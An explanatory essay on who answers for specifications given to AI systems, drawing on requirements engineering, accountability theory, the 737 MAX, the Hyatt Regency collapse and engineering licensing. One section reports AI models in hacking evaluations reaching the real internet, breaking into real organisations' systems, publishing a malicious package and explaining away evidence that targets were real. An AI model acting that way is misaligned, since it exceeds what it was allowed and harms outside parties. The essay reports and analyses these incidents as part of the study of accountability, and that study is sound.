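# Who should be accountable for the specifications given to AI systems

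## What is a specification for an AI system, and what does it mean to answer for one?

A specification is a written statement of what a system must do. Engineers write specifications for bridges, aircraft controls and payroll software, usually before construction begins, and customers later use them to check whether they got what they ordered. Artificial intelligence has made these documents more important. AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, now build whole features from a written description, and the companies that develop general-purpose AI models write down how those models should behave. Sometimes such a system does exactly what its specification says and someone is still harmed. In that case the system has no bug, and any fault lies with the specification or with whoever decided it was good enough.

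Licensed engineering, safety regulation and contract law all have older answers to who is accountable in that situation. Whether those answers apply to AI depends partly on what "specification" and "accountable" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### Requirements, specifications and the setting

In everyday speech, "requirement" and "specification" mean nearly the same thing. The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished them in a series of papers in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such basic matters better. On their account, a requirement is what the people a system serves need to be true of the world once the system is in use. A specification concerns the machine where it interacts with the world, and covers only the signals it can detect and the switches it can operate.

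Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a zoo turnstile. The zoo wants nobody to get in without paying. No software can carry that out directly, because the turnstile sends no signal when a visitor enters. It signals only coins and pushes on the barrier, and the software can lock or unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile close the distance: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. Given those facts, a programmer has something to build, namely a program that keeps the barrier locked whenever the pushes so far have used up the coins so far. (The zoo could have insisted on one coin, one push, one coin, one push. It chose a running count so that a teacher can pay for a whole class at once. Jackson and Zave regard that sort of choice as the customer's prerogative.)

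Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, puts the relation in one line:

E, S ⊢ R

Here E stands for the facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The turnstile symbol means "entails": one can deduce R from E and S without knowing anything more about the environment. Jackson wants entailment rather than a plain "if E and S, then R" because the if-then statement would itself be another claim about the world.

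The relation also divides the labour between people who know the setting, who have to get E and R right, and programmers, who work from S alone. Jackson counts it as a merit that programmers can judge their software without thinking about E or R. This is efficient, but it means a programmer can faultlessly implement a specification that will hurt someone.

### Passing verification and failing validation

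Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification, and the system built to it, meet the real need. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, shows how the two come apart with an example he takes from Jackson. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing and is dangerous in the air, so a designer might write:

- Requirement: reverse thrust is available only while the aircraft is moving on the runway.
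- Specification: enable reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors are pulsing.
- Assumed facts: the sensors pulse if and only if the wheels are turning, and the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

In Easterbrook's simplified version, this software will pass any test against its specification, but the assumption about the wheels is false. In September 1993 a Lufthansa flight landed very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, the flight computer failed to detect the touchdown, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook notes that several things went wrong that day.

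Easterbrook divides the checking into four questions: whether the program meets the specification, whether the specification satisfies the requirement if the stated facts hold, whether anyone missed a requirement, and whether anyone missed a fact about the setting. A machine could in principle settle the first two, given precise enough statements, and Easterbrook calls both verification. A stricter usage limits that term to checking the program against the specification. The last two questions always depend on somebody's judgement about the world, and competent people may disagree.

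An acceptance criterion is a test or threshold that a system must pass before anyone accepts, releases or uses it. Teams usually derive these tests from the specification, so the tests tend to omit whatever the specification omits.

### A hospital example

In an invented case, a hospital orders software that watches patients' vital signs and flags those deteriorating. The supplier's analyst gives an AI model the notes from meetings with ward staff, and the model drafts the specification and the acceptance tests. A manager at the hospital reads the draft and signs it. A coding agent then builds the software, which gives points for each abnormal reading and alerts a nurse when the total reaches a threshold. The software passes every acceptance test. Weeks later, a sensor works loose from a patient's finger. Nobody specified what to do when readings are missing, and a missing reading adds no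 points, so the software treats it as normal. The patient deteriorates, no alert sounds, and the nurse finds out too late.

In Jackson's terms, R is that a nurse learns of a deterioration in time to act, and S is the scoring rule. E has to include the assumption that readings keep arriving, which nobody wrote down. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde uses "expectation" for a related kind of assumption, where a design relies on people behaving in a way the machine cannot enforce. He thinks expectations need special treatment, such as a written procedure for people to follow. One such expectation was that the staff would notice a loose sensor and put it back.

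This omission is harder to excuse than the aircraft's failure, because flight software cannot directly sense that an aircraft is on a runway, whereas a program can easily detect that a reading has not arrived. The tests did not expose the omission because they came from the same notes and used complete records.

The process is ordinary. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a way of working in which AI agents draft the requirements document, point out its ambiguities and suggest acceptance criteria, and a human signs off before design starts. The hospital's document is an AI-written specification, meaning that an AI model drafted all or most of it.

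### Four documents with one name

At least four different things go by the name of specification where AI is concerned.

- The document a coding agent builds from. The hospital's is one, with lines such as "alert the nurses' station within one minute of the score reaching seven".
- The behavioural specification of a general-purpose model, which is the developer's written rules for how the model should behave across uses that nobody can list in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one. A typical rule might be that the model should admit when it is unsure of a medical fact.
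- The tests and thresholds for release. A developer might decide, for instance, to hold back any model that gives usable help with a chemical weapon in more than one of a thousand attempts. These are acceptance criteria, and choosing the number is as much a decision about what is safe enough as any sentence in a design document.
- The instructions for a single task. "Summarise last night's records and list anyone whose score rose" is a specification too, although the doctor who types it would probably not call it one.

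Jackson's relation fits the coding agent's document best, because an engineer can check the finished code against it line by line. It fits trained models less well. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that machine-learning systems are often under-specified, meaning they reach their goals without explicit instructions for doing so. To check a model against its behavioural specification, a developer can only sample its behaviour and see how often it complies.

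Specifications also differ in who writes them. The provider, who develops and supplies an AI system or model, normally writes the behavioural specification and the release tests. The deployer, who puts the system to use, more often writes the task instructions. One company can be both. The hospital's supplier, for example, deploys another company's AI model to draft and build, and is the provider of the resulting software.

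### Causing harm, having a task, being liable, being accountable

Most confusion about AI and blame starts with the several meanings of "responsible." Porter and colleagues sort these meanings using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causing a harm is the broadest way to be responsible for it. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By this test, the causes of the patient's injury include the loose sensor, the model's draft, the manager's signature and the decision to buy the software. Because so many things count as causes, identifying them does not settle who is to blame.

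Having a task is different again, since it concerns what someone has yet to do. The analyst had the task of producing a specification, and so, in a sense, did the AI model. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act otherwise. They also hold that a task fairly given to a person should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not clash with the person's other duties. A manager who must approve two hundred pages of machine-drafted text by Friday while keeping the project on schedule has a task that arguably fails the last two conditions.

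Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. To win a claim in negligence, the usual route in common-law countries, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability in general, which seems slightly too strong, given that they also describe the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit. *What's my role?* (2024) is more careful, stating that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, so liability can fall on someone who did not write, build or sign anything.

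Accountability is the idea that matters most for specifications. The standard definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper about the European Union, which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional association, and need not be the actor's boss. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

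Several practices that are mistaken for accountability don't meet this definition. If the hospital puts its specification on a website, that is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. If the supplier consults the nurses before drafting, that is participation, which comes before the decision, whereas an account comes after it. Accountability in Bovens's sense also doesn't presuppose guilt, and forums often approve of what they hear. A person can be fully accountable for a specification, explain it to an inquiry, and have the inquiry agree that the decision was reasonable at the time.

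The specification owner is the person or organisation entitled to decide what a specification says and bound to answer for it. A sign-off is a recorded act by which a named person accepts responsibility for a document or a decision. A signature is weaker evidence of ownership than it looks, though organisations often take it as proof that they have an owner. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of how coding agents' work gets approved, observes that an approval records that someone with authority acted, but not what that person understood. The hospital manager's signature, for example, doesn't show whether the manager ever thought about missing readings.

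### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what AI systems do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with the ordinary rule that an operator is responsible for the consequences when a machine runs as its manufacturer specified, because the operator accepted the specification by switching it on. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. The rule assumes that the operator has control, because the manual explains what to expect. Matthias argues that learning machines undermine this assumption. They change their own rules as they run, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict them, and it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control. Critics reply that societies already hold people responsible for things they do not fully control. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*,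 gives examples, including strict liability and the professional duties of engineers. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* goes further and argues that if people release systems for which no human can fairly be responsible, they have chosen to do without the social practices that assign responsibility. On that view, a responsibility gap is a reason to make someone responsible in advance, while that person can still refuse to release the system.

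The reply seems right for specifications, where the dispute is over a document that people could have read. The hospital's software does not learn, and anyone who had asked about missing readings could have predicted what it would do. But Matthias's ordinary rule handles the case badly. Under it, the hospital should answer because the software ran as specified. Yet nobody had told the hospital that a missing sensor reading would count as good health, which makes the software rather like the exploding candle.

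### Who is to blame at the hospital?

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He argues that anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, a careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation. By that test, software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users can all be answerable for a single accident with a self-driving vehicle.

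The hospital case similarly involves many people. The ward staff knew that sensors come loose but did not mention it, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. The analyst passed on a draft without asking what it left out. The AI model that produced the draft cannot owe anyone a duty, but the company that developed the model can, though it had never heard of this ward. The engineers who ran the coding agent delivered what the document described. The manager signed. The hospital behind the manager set the timetable and decided who would review the draft, and the supplier behind the analyst sold the result.

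The list also includes the nurse on duty, who trusted a screen that showed no warning. Porter and colleagues warn that blame tends to settle on the nearest human operator, who is often the easiest person to sue but seldom the most culpable. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the negligent safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. The nurse is in a similar position but has a better excuse. Everyone else on the list had some chance, weeks or months earlier, to ask what the software would do when a reading failed to arrive, and it is not obvious which of them had the duty to ask.

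## How much harm comes from wrong specifications rather than faulty building?

Nobody knows precisely. The best-known figure comes from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which examined 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44% of them mainly to an inadequate specification. The figure is less reliable than it looks, but if it is even roughly right, a scheme that holds only builders accountable misses the largest single cause of such incidents.

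### Two counts of what went wrong

The study appeared in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet whose analysis HSE had left unchanged since the first edition in 1995. HSE sorted the incidents by the stage at which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the other shares as 20% for changes after commissioning, 15% for design and implementation, 15% for operation and maintenance, and 6% for installation and commissioning. That works out at 15 incidents for specification and five for design and implementation, the category closest to faulty building.

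HSE chose these incidents to raise awareness, using cases in which somebody could have prevented an obvious defect, and this selection probably favours omissions from specifications. Even a random sample of 34 would be consistent with a true specification share anywhere from about 29% to 61%. Sorting the incidents also took judgement. HSE listed secondary as well as primary causes for 22 of them, and moving five from specification to design would make the two categories equal. The specification share could also be too low, since some of the "changes after commissioning" presumably went wrong because nobody reconsidered what the altered system had to do.

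The other standard source is a 1993 paper by Robyn Lutz on the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz studied errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Most often they arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because developers misunderstood how the software connected with everything around it. (Lutz's "requirements" are mostly specifications in Zave and Jackson's sense.)

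Testers found these errors during integration and system testing, and none of them hurt anyone. The blogger acolyer (2017), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, points out that the development process arguably worked, since the problems came to light before deployment. The timing also skews the count, because by the time engineers assemble a whole system, earlier tests have usually removed many simple coding errors and left the errors they could not expose. The errors also come from only two spacecraft from one laboratory, which is an unusual sample.

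The two studies support the modest claim that wrong specifications are common in systems built by competent people, but they don't justify applying a particular percentage to AI. Neither study weights its cases by how much harm they did.

### A test for a specification error

A more basic objection to counts like these is that a determined analyst can classify almost any failure as a specification error. When a weld cracks, someone can say that the specification should have required better weld inspections. If the label were used that way, builders would almost never be held accountable for failures.

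We can distinguish wrong specifications from faulty building by asking, for each defect, whether a team that followed every checkable clause of the specification, as it stood at the time, would still have produced the defect. If not, the error lies in the building. If so, the specification was wrong if someone could have written a clause that prevented the defect, using what people knew or could have found out then. If nobody could have, the defect came from bad luck or ignorance, and neither the specification's author nor the builder erred.

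*Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident handbook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that normally drew its firefighting water from a high-pressure supply, with an alarm that sounded if the pressure fell. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. This was a specification error, because even a perfectly built low-pressure alarm would have stayed silent. A designer could have asked for a device that detected whether water was available. If the pressure had dropped and the alarm had failed to sound, it would have been a building error, as it is when a coding agent misreads a correct specification.

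The test includes the word "checkable" because a customer could otherwise write "the system shall be safe" and make every accident a breach by the builder, without telling the builder what to build. In large projects, one team's design becomes the next team's specification, so the test has to be applied at each layer. The error belongs to the layer where a team was given a sound document and produced an unsound one.

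The second question is harder because hindsight can distort the answer. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observe that engineers of complicated systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment. Some requirements that look like omissions after an accident could not have been known beforehand. An investigator therefore needs evidence from before the accident, such as a test result or a warning that someone disregarded.

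### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), later examined how Boeing had assessed the safety of MCAS.

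According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS pushed the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and either of two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again after five seconds.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. It did so more than 20 times in about the last six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than its right. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the flight recorders show that MCAS behaved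 much as Boeing had designed it to.

In one of the decisions behind that design, Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, meaning an unlikely event that might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. Its scheme had two worse classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the safety requirements for equipment and training are.

Boeing checked the hazard class by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots never experienced the other effects of that failure, such as a violently shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016, repeated the simulator assessment and kept the same hazard class.

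The classification rested on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it with ordinary skill. Boeing took this assumption from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and used it for all its models. Courthouse News puts the assumed reaction time at four seconds, but Fortune (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous activation. The NTSB found that the crews of both accident flights did not react as Boeing had assumed. Nor did the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, who faced the same sensor fault and landed safely after switching off the automatic trim.

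The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, concludes that Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The FAA accepted Boeing's safety assessments, including the assumption about pilots, and certified the aircraft in March 2017 with the single-sensor trigger in place. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* notes that some of the people authorised to do certification work for the FAA were Boeing employees. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, which the committee's staff took as evidence that the regulations needed fixing.

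By the test above, the reliance on one sensor is a specification error, because programmers who followed the design faithfully would still have built it that way, and someone could have written a better clause. *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2020) reports that the FAA later made Boeing change the design, and would not let the aircraft fly again until MCAS took readings from two sensors. The test pilot's ten seconds show that the danger could have been found six years before the first crash.

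AirInsight reports that MCAS violated Boeing's own guideline that the system should have no "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft. The mistake was in the specification, although breaking a Boeing rule might suggest faulty building. The guideline was too vague for any programmer to test code against, and the engineers writing the specification made the mistake when they turned it into a trigger and a threshold.

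The same aircraft also had a building error. Boeing had specified that every aircraft should alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed. The delivered software showed the alert only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator, so it did not work on most of the fleet.

### Anthropic's models on the open internet

AI has nothing like HSE's count, but in 2026 Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of some of its own failures. The company tests how well a Claude model can hack before releasing it. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In four incidents, the models reached the real internet and broke into real organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed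 it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside firm called Irregular, had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. If the companies had agreed on a sealed network and someone set up a machine wrongly, that was a building error. If each company thought the other was responsible for sealing it, the specification was at fault.

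The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. That was a specification error, and the false statement about the internet made it worse. "You have no internet access" describes the setting, which is part of Jackson's E, but the testers relied on it in place of a rule, so the prompts contained no instruction to stay off the internet. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state the scope in every prompt and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

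In July Anthropic largely blamed the break-ins on the bad instructions, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It withdrew that view on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), saying that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and for recklessness in pursuing the task.

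Anthropic replayed the incidents with altered evidence, and the results differed by model. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but thought the attack was authorised. In the replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. When researchers inserted a note from the operator forbidding access, the rate fell to zero. A properly written prompt would probably have prevented most of the harm in that incident.

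Mythos 5 behaved differently. Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems when researchers showed them each piece on its own. During the incident itself, the model's reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to write that the target might be real but hardly changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement made it abandon its plan. Anthropic also built simulated exercises that did state a scope but could not be solved within it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of them, against about 30% for two newer models. These rates may not carry over to real systems, but they suggest that correcting the prompt would not have been enough for this model.

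For the model's own conduct, Anthropic's behavioural specification is the specification and training is the building. Anthropic holds that Claude should behave appropriately even when other safeguards fail. By that standard Mythos 5 has a building error, and Anthropic has found one decision that probably contributed to it. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one of them with exercises that reward accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, which staff found more usable, and now regards leaving out those exercises as a mistake. The acceptance tests did not reveal the problem because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

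Anthropic investigated itself, and how it divides the blame affects its own reputation and Irregular's. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts and its staff for a separate investigation. The facts about the network connection, though, are not in dispute. Anthropic wrote the prompt, Irregular built the environment, and neither checked that the sentence about the internet was true. Anthropic now wants that check done before every evaluation.

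## What does a licensed engineer take on by signing?

Licensed engineering has a rule against gaps like the one between Anthropic and Irregular. In the United States, a licensed engineer normally has to sign the structural drawings and specifications for a public building. The engineer who signs is responsible for the engineering decisions in them, including those other people made. An engineer who signs for work they did not direct commits misconduct, and cannot later use that lack of direction as a defence.

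### From the licence to the loss of it

Each US state licenses its own engineers. Texas set up its board in 1937 in response to a school explosion in New London, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), describe the usual route to a licence: an accredited four-year degree, an eight-hour examination on the fundamentals of engineering, four years' experience, a second examination, and recommendations from licensed engineers. In general, only licence holders may offer engineering services directly to the public or authorise designs that need a state agency's approval. Only the person who authorises such a design needs a licence, however many people work on it.

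States require the authorising engineer to have been in responsible charge of the work, because that arrangement would be worthless if engineers could sign any document they were given. The Alabama State Board of Registration for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, in its *Definitions*, explains the term as "direct control, personal supervision of, and legal responsibility for the engineering work". The engineer must have made the decisions on technical policy and design, and exercised professional judgement on every engineering matter in the plans and specifications.

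Under the same definitions, someone who selects tests in order to develop design criteria is practising engineering, but someone who only compares materials with an existing specification is not. Alabama in effect reserves much of the work of setting criteria for licensed engineers, while letting careful people without a licence do much of the verification.

California has a practical test of whether an engineer was really in charge. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, the engineer who signs must be able to answer questions from other licensed engineers who are competent in the field. The questions can cover the design criteria, the methods of analysis, the choice of materials and the economics of the alternatives. The engineer doesn't have to defend the decisions as if under cross-examination, but must show that he or she made them, or reviewed and approved them,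 and knew enough to do so. A signature alone can't show this. The test requires less than accountability in Bovens's sense, which includes justifying the decision. The hospital manager who signed the AI-written specification would still have failed this test at the first question about missing readings.

The engineer then applies a seal, a stamp bearing a name and licence number. According to the New York State Education Department's *Guidelines for Professional Engineering Practice in New York State*, the seal means that the engineer takes professional responsibility for the work and that, to the best of the engineer's knowledge, it is accurate, complies with current codes and follows customary standards of practice. In Alabama, an engineer's certification is expressly not a guarantee, and the standard of care is what other engineers ordinarily achieve in similar circumstances.

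An engineer can lose their licence for a serious failure, though an ordinary mistake may not be enough. In Alabama, the grounds include incompetence, misconduct and gross negligence, and the board defines gross negligence as reckless disregard for the rights, safety or welfare of others.

### Plan stamping

Engineers use the term "plan stamping" for sealing work that one did not direct. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, publishes opinions on example cases. In one case, a public agency wants to repair its underground pipes. The agency's engineers study the pipes and choose a repair method for each stretch. Engineers at a consulting firm turn those choices into drawings, but the agency never gives the firm the data on the pipes' condition. The agency then asks the firm's engineer, who is qualified to design such repairs and has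 reviewed the drawings, to seal them.

The ethics board concluded that it would be unethical for the consultant to seal them, and that the agency's own engineers should do so, since they made the decisions. Without the missing data, the consultant had, in Jackson's terms, S (the chosen repairs) but not E (the state of the pipes), and so could not tell whether the repairs would work. Anyone relying on the seal would have assumed that a competent engineer had made that judgment.

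It is harder to say how much direction is enough. In an earlier case, the chief engineer of a large firm, unable to check every design in detail, sealed the designs out of confidence in the staff. The ethics board called this unethical. Engineers objected that the ruling made much of normal practice unethical, and in a 1990 case the board relaxed it, allowing an engineer to seal other people's work after checking it "in some detail". The board explained that its code must not impose an impossible standard. That is sensible, but it also means that the standard for judging engineers depends partly on their usual practice.

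NSPE's current definition of responsible charge looks stricter. It requires active engagement from conception to completion, and excludes an engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them. New York is more lenient in certain situations, such as house plans bought by post or a restaurant chain's standard design. In those situations, an engineer can seal work prepared by others if they write a thorough evaluation of it and keep that evaluation for at least six years, but they may then have to answer for all of the work as if they had prepared it themselves. Whether review alone can ever be enough therefore depends on the state, and this matters much more now that a machine can produce the whole draft.

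### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways suspended above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed onto a crowd. The Missouri Court of Appeals put the death toll at 114 in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), though NIST (2011), the federal standards agency whose predecessor investigated the collapse, gives 113. The court was reviewing the licences of two structural engineers. Jack Gillum was president of the engineering firm, G.C.E., and his seal was on the drawings. Daniel Duncan worked under him and ran the project.

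The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both, so the upper walkway did not have to support the lower. Each rod was connected to a steel beam at each walkway. If one connection on a walkway failed, the whole walkway would fall.

Duncan testified that he had meant the steel fabricator, Havens, to design those connections. Custom allowed this if the engineer made it clear on the drawings. But Duncan's drawings showed what looked like finished connections, and left out load figures that had appeared on his preliminary sketches. Havens assumed the design was complete and prepared its detailed shop drawings accordingly.

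The connections as drawn had 60% of the strength that the city's building code required. Havens then ran into fabrication problems and proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one on a second set of rods, instead of hanging both from the same rods. This doubled the load on the upper connections, which now had to carry both walkways. Doubling the load would by itself cut the 60% to 30%, and federal investigators put the connections as built at 31%. Duncan approved the change without the necessary calculations. When a technician asked about it, he said it was "basically the same as the one rod concept", and he assured the architect that it was safe.

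The firm had further chances to find the mistake. Its procedures called for a detailed check of such connections when the shop drawings came in, but nobody did one. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, the owner paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel, but the firm checked only the roof steel and then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

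This was a specification error in the sense used above. A fabricator who followed the approved drawings exactly would still have built connections with less than a third of the required strength. An ordinary calculation would have revealed the shortfall.

After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found Duncan grossly negligent, which it defined as showing "a conscious indifference to a professional duty". It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failings and his own, including sealing a drawing without making sure anyone had reviewed it. The licensing board revoked both licences and the firm's authority to practise. The court upheld the revocations but threw out one finding against Gillum because the board had never charged him with it.

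The engineers' main defence was that structural engineers customarily relied on fabricators to design connections. The court did not object to engineers delegating this work, but held that they remained responsible for it. Under Missouri's statute, an engineer who sealed any of the plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a statement disclaiming particular documents, and custom could not override the statute. The court also pointed out that the fabricator's employees were exempt from licensing, so the board could not discipline them. It found it inconceivable that the legislature had intended to let engineers transfer responsibility to such people.

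Gillum also testified that he could not accept responsibility for what Havens's staff drew, because they did not work under his direction and he had no authority over them. Matthias makes much the same argument about learning machines, and it has some merit. But before signing, Gillum could have reviewed the connections or disclaimed responsibility for them in writing. A disclaimer would have been awkward, since G.C.E. had contracted to supply all the structural engineering. The owner would presumably have asked who was designing the connections, and that conversation might well have prevented the collapse.

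The court thought engineers could be disciplined even if their work had harmed no one. The engineers had breached their duty, at the latest, when the defective design went into the building with their approval. The board also brought charges over a third walkway in the same lobby, which had not fallen but had a "high probability" of failing during the life of the building. A negligence claim, by contrast, requires harm. Some civil litigants have cited *Duncan* to argue that a seal alone creates a duty towards them, as *Alternate Theories of Liability* notes, but the case decided only who could keep a licence.

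Missouri has a whole-project rule, but California lets an engineer take charge of part of a project and answer for that part. In NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification*, the ethics board recalls an earlier case in which an engineer designed the interface between a manufacturer's alarm system and a building's existing speakers, and sealed the manufacturer's plans as well. The board thought it would have been far better for the engineer to seal only the interface drawings and have another engineer seal the manufacturer's plans.

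### What the client still decides

The Hyatt's owner and architects wanted walkways hanging over a busy lobby, and that was their choice to make. The engineer's seal covers engineering decisions, and California requires the engineer in charge to make those that could create a hazard to life, health, property or public welfare. The client still decides what the building is for, how it looks and how much to spend on it, much as the zoo could choose a running count of coins.

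The client's choices affect how careful the engineer has to be. The court held that the level of care rises in proportion to the harm a design could do, and walkways above a crowd could do great harm. The owner was also entitled to a structurally sound building without having to ask for one, and a client can't waive that requirement by insisting on something cheaper. NSPE's code forbids engineers to seal plans that do not conform to the applicable standards, and requires them to notify the authorities and withdraw if the client insists.

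So the client keeps most of R, and the law adds a minimum of safety to it. The engineer is responsible for S, and for whether S will achieve that minimum given the facts a competent engineer would have established. A building code makes this division much easier to enforce. The code had already set the required strength of the Hyatt's connections, so once investigators had measured them at 31% of it, nobody needed to argue about the requirement.

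### Engineers who need no licence

Most engineers never seal anything. Knight and Leveson report that about 40% of civil engineers were licensed in 2001, the highest share in any branch, compared with only 10% of electrical engineers. Nearly all states exempt engineers employed in industry or by the federal government from licensing.

The licensing exemption does limited damage on a building site, because an exempt fabricator's work must still be covered by a licensed engineer's drawings. A mass-produced product often has no such engineer. The people at Boeing who let a single sensor trigger MCAS probably didn't need a state licence. Employees who write an AI company's specifications usually wouldn't need one either, even if a state classified their work as engineering.

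### Licensing software engineers

Texas tried to extend the system to software. In June 1998 its board recognised software engineering as a branch it would license and asked the main US computing societies to help define the examination. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), refused. Its council voted against licensing in May 1999, calling it premature and unlikely to improve software, and in June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee that it thought had become too closely tied to the Texas effort (ACM, 2002).

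The objection most relevant to specifications was that engineers had no firm standard to sign against. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a defence of the ACM council's vote, observes that there are no building codes for programs and concludes that no test could assure the public that a licensed person's software was safe. Other objections were more practical. Candidates would have to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics for the fundamentals examination, and the Texas scheme covered consultants but not the employees who produced most safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson, who led an ACM task force on the question, also asked which of the many people involved would need a licence, and listed requirements writers first.

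Knight and Leveson also saw a legal danger in licensing. US courts had rejected malpractice suits against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. Licensing would remove that protection, and juries and insurers might end up deciding what counted as good engineering. That may be a danger to the quality of software, but for someone injured by the software, it could be the main attraction of licensing.

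In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (2002), the computer scientist David Parnas argued that the usual conditions for licensing a profession now applied to software development as much as to any other, because software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft.

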